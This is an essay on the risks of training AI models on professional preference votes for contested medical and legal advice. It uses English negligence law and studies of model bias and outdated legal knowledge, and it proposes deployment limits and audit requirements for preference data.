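Suppose twenty clinicians compare two replies to the man with the slow-growing prostate tumour. All twenty pick the one that recommends regular tests, because it is clear and kind. It doesn't mention surgery, which they consider a reasonable alternative. Even so, a UK doctor who gave this advice would probably breach her duty to tell the patient about reasonable alternatives, a duty the UK Supreme Court restated in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023).

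Suppose ten lawyers compare two opinions on whether a supplier's liability cap would hold up in court. All ten prefer the first, which relies on a case that a higher court overruled last year. None of them looked the case up. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges about text that seems persuasive and well written but contains obvious substantive errors.

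Finding the two faults required checking the opinion against later cases and the reply against the duty to inform. Adding more judges would not have exposed either fault.

### How English courts treat several responsible answers

Developers can often show that an answer to a contested task is permissible even if nobody can show that it is right. English negligence law has dealt with this problem for decades, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) recounts the two leading cases.

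In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or manual restraint. Doctors at the time differed on whether to use these precautions, and the claim failed. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Critical care and the law* notes that a practice can meet this standard even if only a minority of doctors follow it.

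*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) sets a limit by requiring that the experts' opinion have a logical basis and that they have weighed the risks against the benefits. Otherwise, a court can find the doctor negligent even though other doctors support her. Courts rarely do this, and the defence won in *Bolitho* itself, which concerned a decision not to put a breathing tube into a small child. The principle also applies to other professions. isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, an entry in a reference service for surveyors, presents the case as a guide to expert evidence in professional negligence.

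Suppose 15 of 100 cardiologists prefer an unusual treatment. If they can defend it, they may count as a responsible body of medical opinion, but a majority vote would remove their view from the training data. Support from the other 85 would not protect a practice that has no logical basis, because courts look at the experts' reasons, which a preference alone does not include.

In *McCulloch*, a Scottish case, the court applied the same test even to a cardiologist's decision not to offer a treatment. She did not offer anti-inflammatory drugs to a 39-year-old man because he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died days later. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but the family lost because a responsible body of opinion supported her decision.

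The UK Supreme Court gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor considers four reasonable. If a responsible body of opinion supports ruling out the other six, she need not mention them. But she must explain the advantages and risks of all four to the patient, not just the one she recommends. Doctors' preferences can therefore help decide which treatments are reasonable, but not which of those this patient should have.

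A practice can pass both tests without being the best available. The tests also apply to a professional who can explain her decision. In *McCulloch*, counsel for the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, argued that a doctor "has to show her workings". A model trained on votes cannot provide the voters' reasoning, because votes don't record it.

### Minority practices and local habits

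Training with a low $\beta$ makes a model almost certain to give the answer that a modest majority of the judges prefer, so a respectable minority practice can disappear from its answers. If most cardiologists on the panel prefer a reply that leaves out the anti-inflammatory drugs, the model may almost never recommend those drugs to patients like Mr McCulloch.

The best evidence that finished models behave like this comes from *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* The team gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 physicians in the United States and put each dilemma to twelve language models ten times each. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and models' answers varied no more where physicians were more divided. However, each physician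 answered each dilemma only once, so the experiment compares repeated answers from one model with single answers from 25 people. A single physician might be just as consistent if asked repeatedly. The team also didn't test the models before preference training, so other parts of the models' training may explain the result.

A model can also carry one institution's habits to another. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies triage, in which emergency staff sort patients by urgency. Triage rules change over time and differ between countries and between hospitals, and staff often learn them on the job because few hospitals publish them. If a model is trained on the preferences of nurses in Boston, a hospital in Leeds that uses it may adopt Boston's priorities without anyone deciding that it should.

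Lee's team found that a model matched nurses' triage decisions for 57% of patients without examples, and for 68% when it saw 40 similar cases from earlier years of the same records. Local examples therefore seem to help, but the team warns that the nurses' first assessments contain mistakes, so a decision that matches theirs may still be wrong.

The UK Judiciary warns judges that chatbots' answers about the law often rely heavily on American and historic material. This is a warning rather than a measurement, but an English client who receives American advice about her liability clause may have no way to notice.

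### Shared errors and outdated rules

If every judge makes the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a mark of quality. Suppose doctors tend to prefer a reassuring reply when a woman reports chest pain and an urgent one when a man reports the same pain. The doctors would largely agree with one another, and adding more of them would only make the result look more certain.

Lee and colleagues tested models for such differences. They took real emergency records and wrote twelve versions of each, changing only the patient's sex and race, which gave 2,280 cases. The models assigned different levels of urgency to men and women with identical symptoms, and the differences were larger in some racial groups. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and the team assumed that sex should never affect triage, though they acknowledge that it sometimes may. They also did not trace the differences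 to their source, which could be professionals' preferences or the text the models first learned from. A developer can still run the same test on a reward model before and after adding each group's judgments.

Preference data can also become outdated when the rules that raters followed change. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court decided that responsible medical opinion no longer determines which risks a doctor must disclose, and that doctors must disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. Doctors' preferences about consent advice collected in 2014 would have reflected habits that fell short of the law a year later.

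Models don't reliably correct for such changes. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested whether models recognise that a later case overruled an earlier one. The best model reached only about 80%, and all of them did worse on older cases.

Training only on recent judgments doesn't fully solve the problem, because older law still governs some disputes. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), models scored over 70% when the newer version of a law applied, but below 25% when the older version did. Simple hints about how laws apply over time improved the results substantially. Neither study trained a model on outdated preferences, so they don't show how much harm this does. But they are a reason to record the date of every judgment and to state the relevant date in every legal question.

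### The same advice for everyone

Suppose 10,000 men with slow-growing tumours each see one clinician, and 55% of clinicians favour surgery while 45% think it would do more harm than the tumour. About 4,500 of the men will be advised against surgery. If they all consult one model instead, every man may get the same recommendation, and asking the model again would not give him a second opinion.

This can happen even if the models on the market differ. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, twelve models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did in how they weighed the patient's wishes, benefit, harm and fairness. But a patient gets whichever model the hospital bought. Four of the models gave the patient's wishes between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The exact weights are uncertain because they changed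 when other physicians marked which values each option promoted. Even so, three of the four models remained the furthest from the physician panel.

The team suggests showing clinicians advice from several models, but did not test whether this improves their decisions. Whoever picks the models also influences the result, much as whoever picks the surgeons and oncologists for a human panel does.

### Nobody to answer for the advice

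If the man has surgery and regrets it, he may ask why the model recommended it. A human surgeon can give her reasons. The developer can tell him that the reward model learned from, for example, 12,000 comparisons, but usually not which of them led to this answer or whether any of the judges had a patient like him in mind.

Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a hospital or company that failed to keep or disclose records within its control. The argument concerns diagnostic systems and excludes generative models, but its point about missing records seems to apply to both. Professionals also can't pass responsibility to the panel. The UK Judiciary reminds judges that they are personally responsible for anything issued in their name, and lawyers are responsible for what they submit to a court.

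### Four ways to answer when experts differ

A model doesn't have to choose between competing professional judgements. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three alternatives, and a developer can add a fourth by handing the case to a person.

**Present the range.** The model's response covers every reasonable answer, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. The tumour patient would read about surgery, regular tests and waiting for symptoms, with the risks of each. This comes closest to what a UK doctor must do and leaves the choice to the patient. Deciding what counts as reasonable is difficult. A list that is too wide gives a fringe view the same standing as an established one, and in *McCulloch* the court also worried about bombarding patients with information. *Ten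 years on* stresses that the Bolam test has never required a doctor to canvass every view her colleagues might hold. A developer needs a panel to narrow the list and should record the panel's reasons.

Current models already do part of this. In the study of 50 dilemmas, their explanations mentioned on average 86% of the values that favoured either option. But about 99% of responses recommended one option, even when models were allowed to decline to choose. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier method needed a group of models and another model to merge their answers.

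One option is for the model to follow a school or jurisdiction named by the user or developer, such as Scots law or a particular clinical guideline. Lawyers need this anyway, because which country's law applies is usually not a matter of preference. It also gives auditors a definite standard to check against. However, somebody has to decide which schools to offer, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can turn into stereotypes. Users may also not know which school to choose, as with a patient asking about oncology.

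A model can give the answers that a school of professional thought expects without applying that school's values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one area it examined, models were about equally accurate in their outputs even though they scored very differently on following an organisation's way of deciding. An auditor should therefore read the model's explanations and test it on cases where the schools would disagree.

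A model can **answer in proportion to professional opinion**, so that if 55% of clinicians favour surgery, it recommends surgery 55% of the time. This preserves minority views, and it is the right design for a model that simulates a profession, for example to test a survey. It also resembles current practice, where a patient's treatment depends partly on which doctor is on duty. As advice it is hard to defend, because two men with the same tumour and the same wishes could get different recommendations by chance. A harmful view held by 5% of the profession would also reach 500 of the 10,000 patients unless someone removed it first. It is usually better to tell every patient that clinicians are divided, and in roughly what proportions.

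**The model can refer the case to a person.** A solicitor can ask the client with the £80,000 offer what two more years of worry would mean to her, and can be held accountable for her advice. But she costs money and belongs to one school of thought, and the UK Judiciary notes that a chatbot may be some litigants' only source of advice. Referral also requires the model to recognise contested cases. Its wavering is a poor signal of these, since the twelve models did not waver more where physicians disagreed. The developer should use the panel's recorded disagreements to decide which kinds of case to refer.

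For the tumour and the settlement offer, it seems best to present a short list and then refer the person to a professional. For the liability clause, following the stated jurisdiction and side matters more, because a lawyer acting for the supplier has no use for a balanced draft.

### The case for using preferences anyway

Someone who objects to training on preferences has to propose something better. Fixed labels involve the same disputes but make them harder to see. One of Lee's datasets records a single triage level for each patient, based on a nurse's first assessment, and doesn't show whether a colleague would have disagreed. If a developer labels surgery "correct" for the tumour patient, the training data won't show that 45% oppose it.

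Individual professionals are inconsistent too. The pathologists who saw the same biopsy twice repeated a borderline diagnosis only about half the time, so a patient who insists on a human opinion may get one that the same pathologist would change a month later. A model that treats similar cases alike has an advantage over them. Analysts can also inspect recorded preferences for bias, compare surgeons with oncologists, and remove judgments that a new ruling has made obsolete, which they can't do with a doctor's unwritten habits.

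These are good reasons to prefer comparisons to fixed labels on contested tasks, and to reject the idea that human advice is free of the same faults. But they don't show that the answers people approve of are correct. Inspection is also an advantage only if the developer kept the records and lets someone see them, which few do. And a flaw in a widely used model affects far more people than one careless doctor does.

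### From use without review to no use

The table below proposes limits for a model trained on preferences. If more than one row fits, the lower one applies.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use without review | Any answer that passes the automatic checks is acceptable, and a poor choice is cheap to undo | Choosing the clearer of two appointment letters |
| Use with regular sample checks | Professionals rank the answers alike, and cases with known answers show how often the model is wrong | Deciding which retinal images a specialist should read first |
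| A professional approves every answer | Several answers are defensible, and she has the time and documents to spot a bad one | A first draft of the liability clause |
| The model only sets out options, and the client decides with a professional | Professionals rank the answers differently, or the choice depends on what the client values | Surgery for the slow-growing tumour; the £80,000 offer |
| No use | Nobody can identify the judges, or they worked under different rules; or an error would be grave and nobody can check the answer in time | Recommending that a hospital detain a psychiatric patient, based on votes from unknown judges |

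A model can move down the table even if it hasn't changed. For example, if a court overrules a leading case on liability caps, the clause drafter belongs in the bottom row until someone finds the affected judgments and retests the model. A model can also move up, for example if the developer replaces anonymous votes with those of a documented panel.

For each set of preferences, the developer should be able to show an auditor:

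- each judge's profession, specialty, years of experience and place of practice, under a code if the names are confidential;
- whom the judges usually act for, who paid them and how the developer found them;
- which groups are missing, and how many people declined or dropped out;
- the date of each judgment, and the law or guideline in force at the time;
- what the judges saw, how long they took, and whether they could choose a tie or decline;
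- how the votes split between groups, with any written reasons;
- who decided how much weight each group would get, and why;
- who can still contact the judges if someone challenges an answer.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* shows that a paper can give much of the necessary information about its participants in a few sentences. It reports that the 25 physicians were licensed, practised in the United States, were recruited mainly through academic medical centres and each volunteered about an hour, and that the results were not adjusted for specialty, region or type of practice. That is enough for a hospital in Leeds to see that it needs to ask its own doctors.
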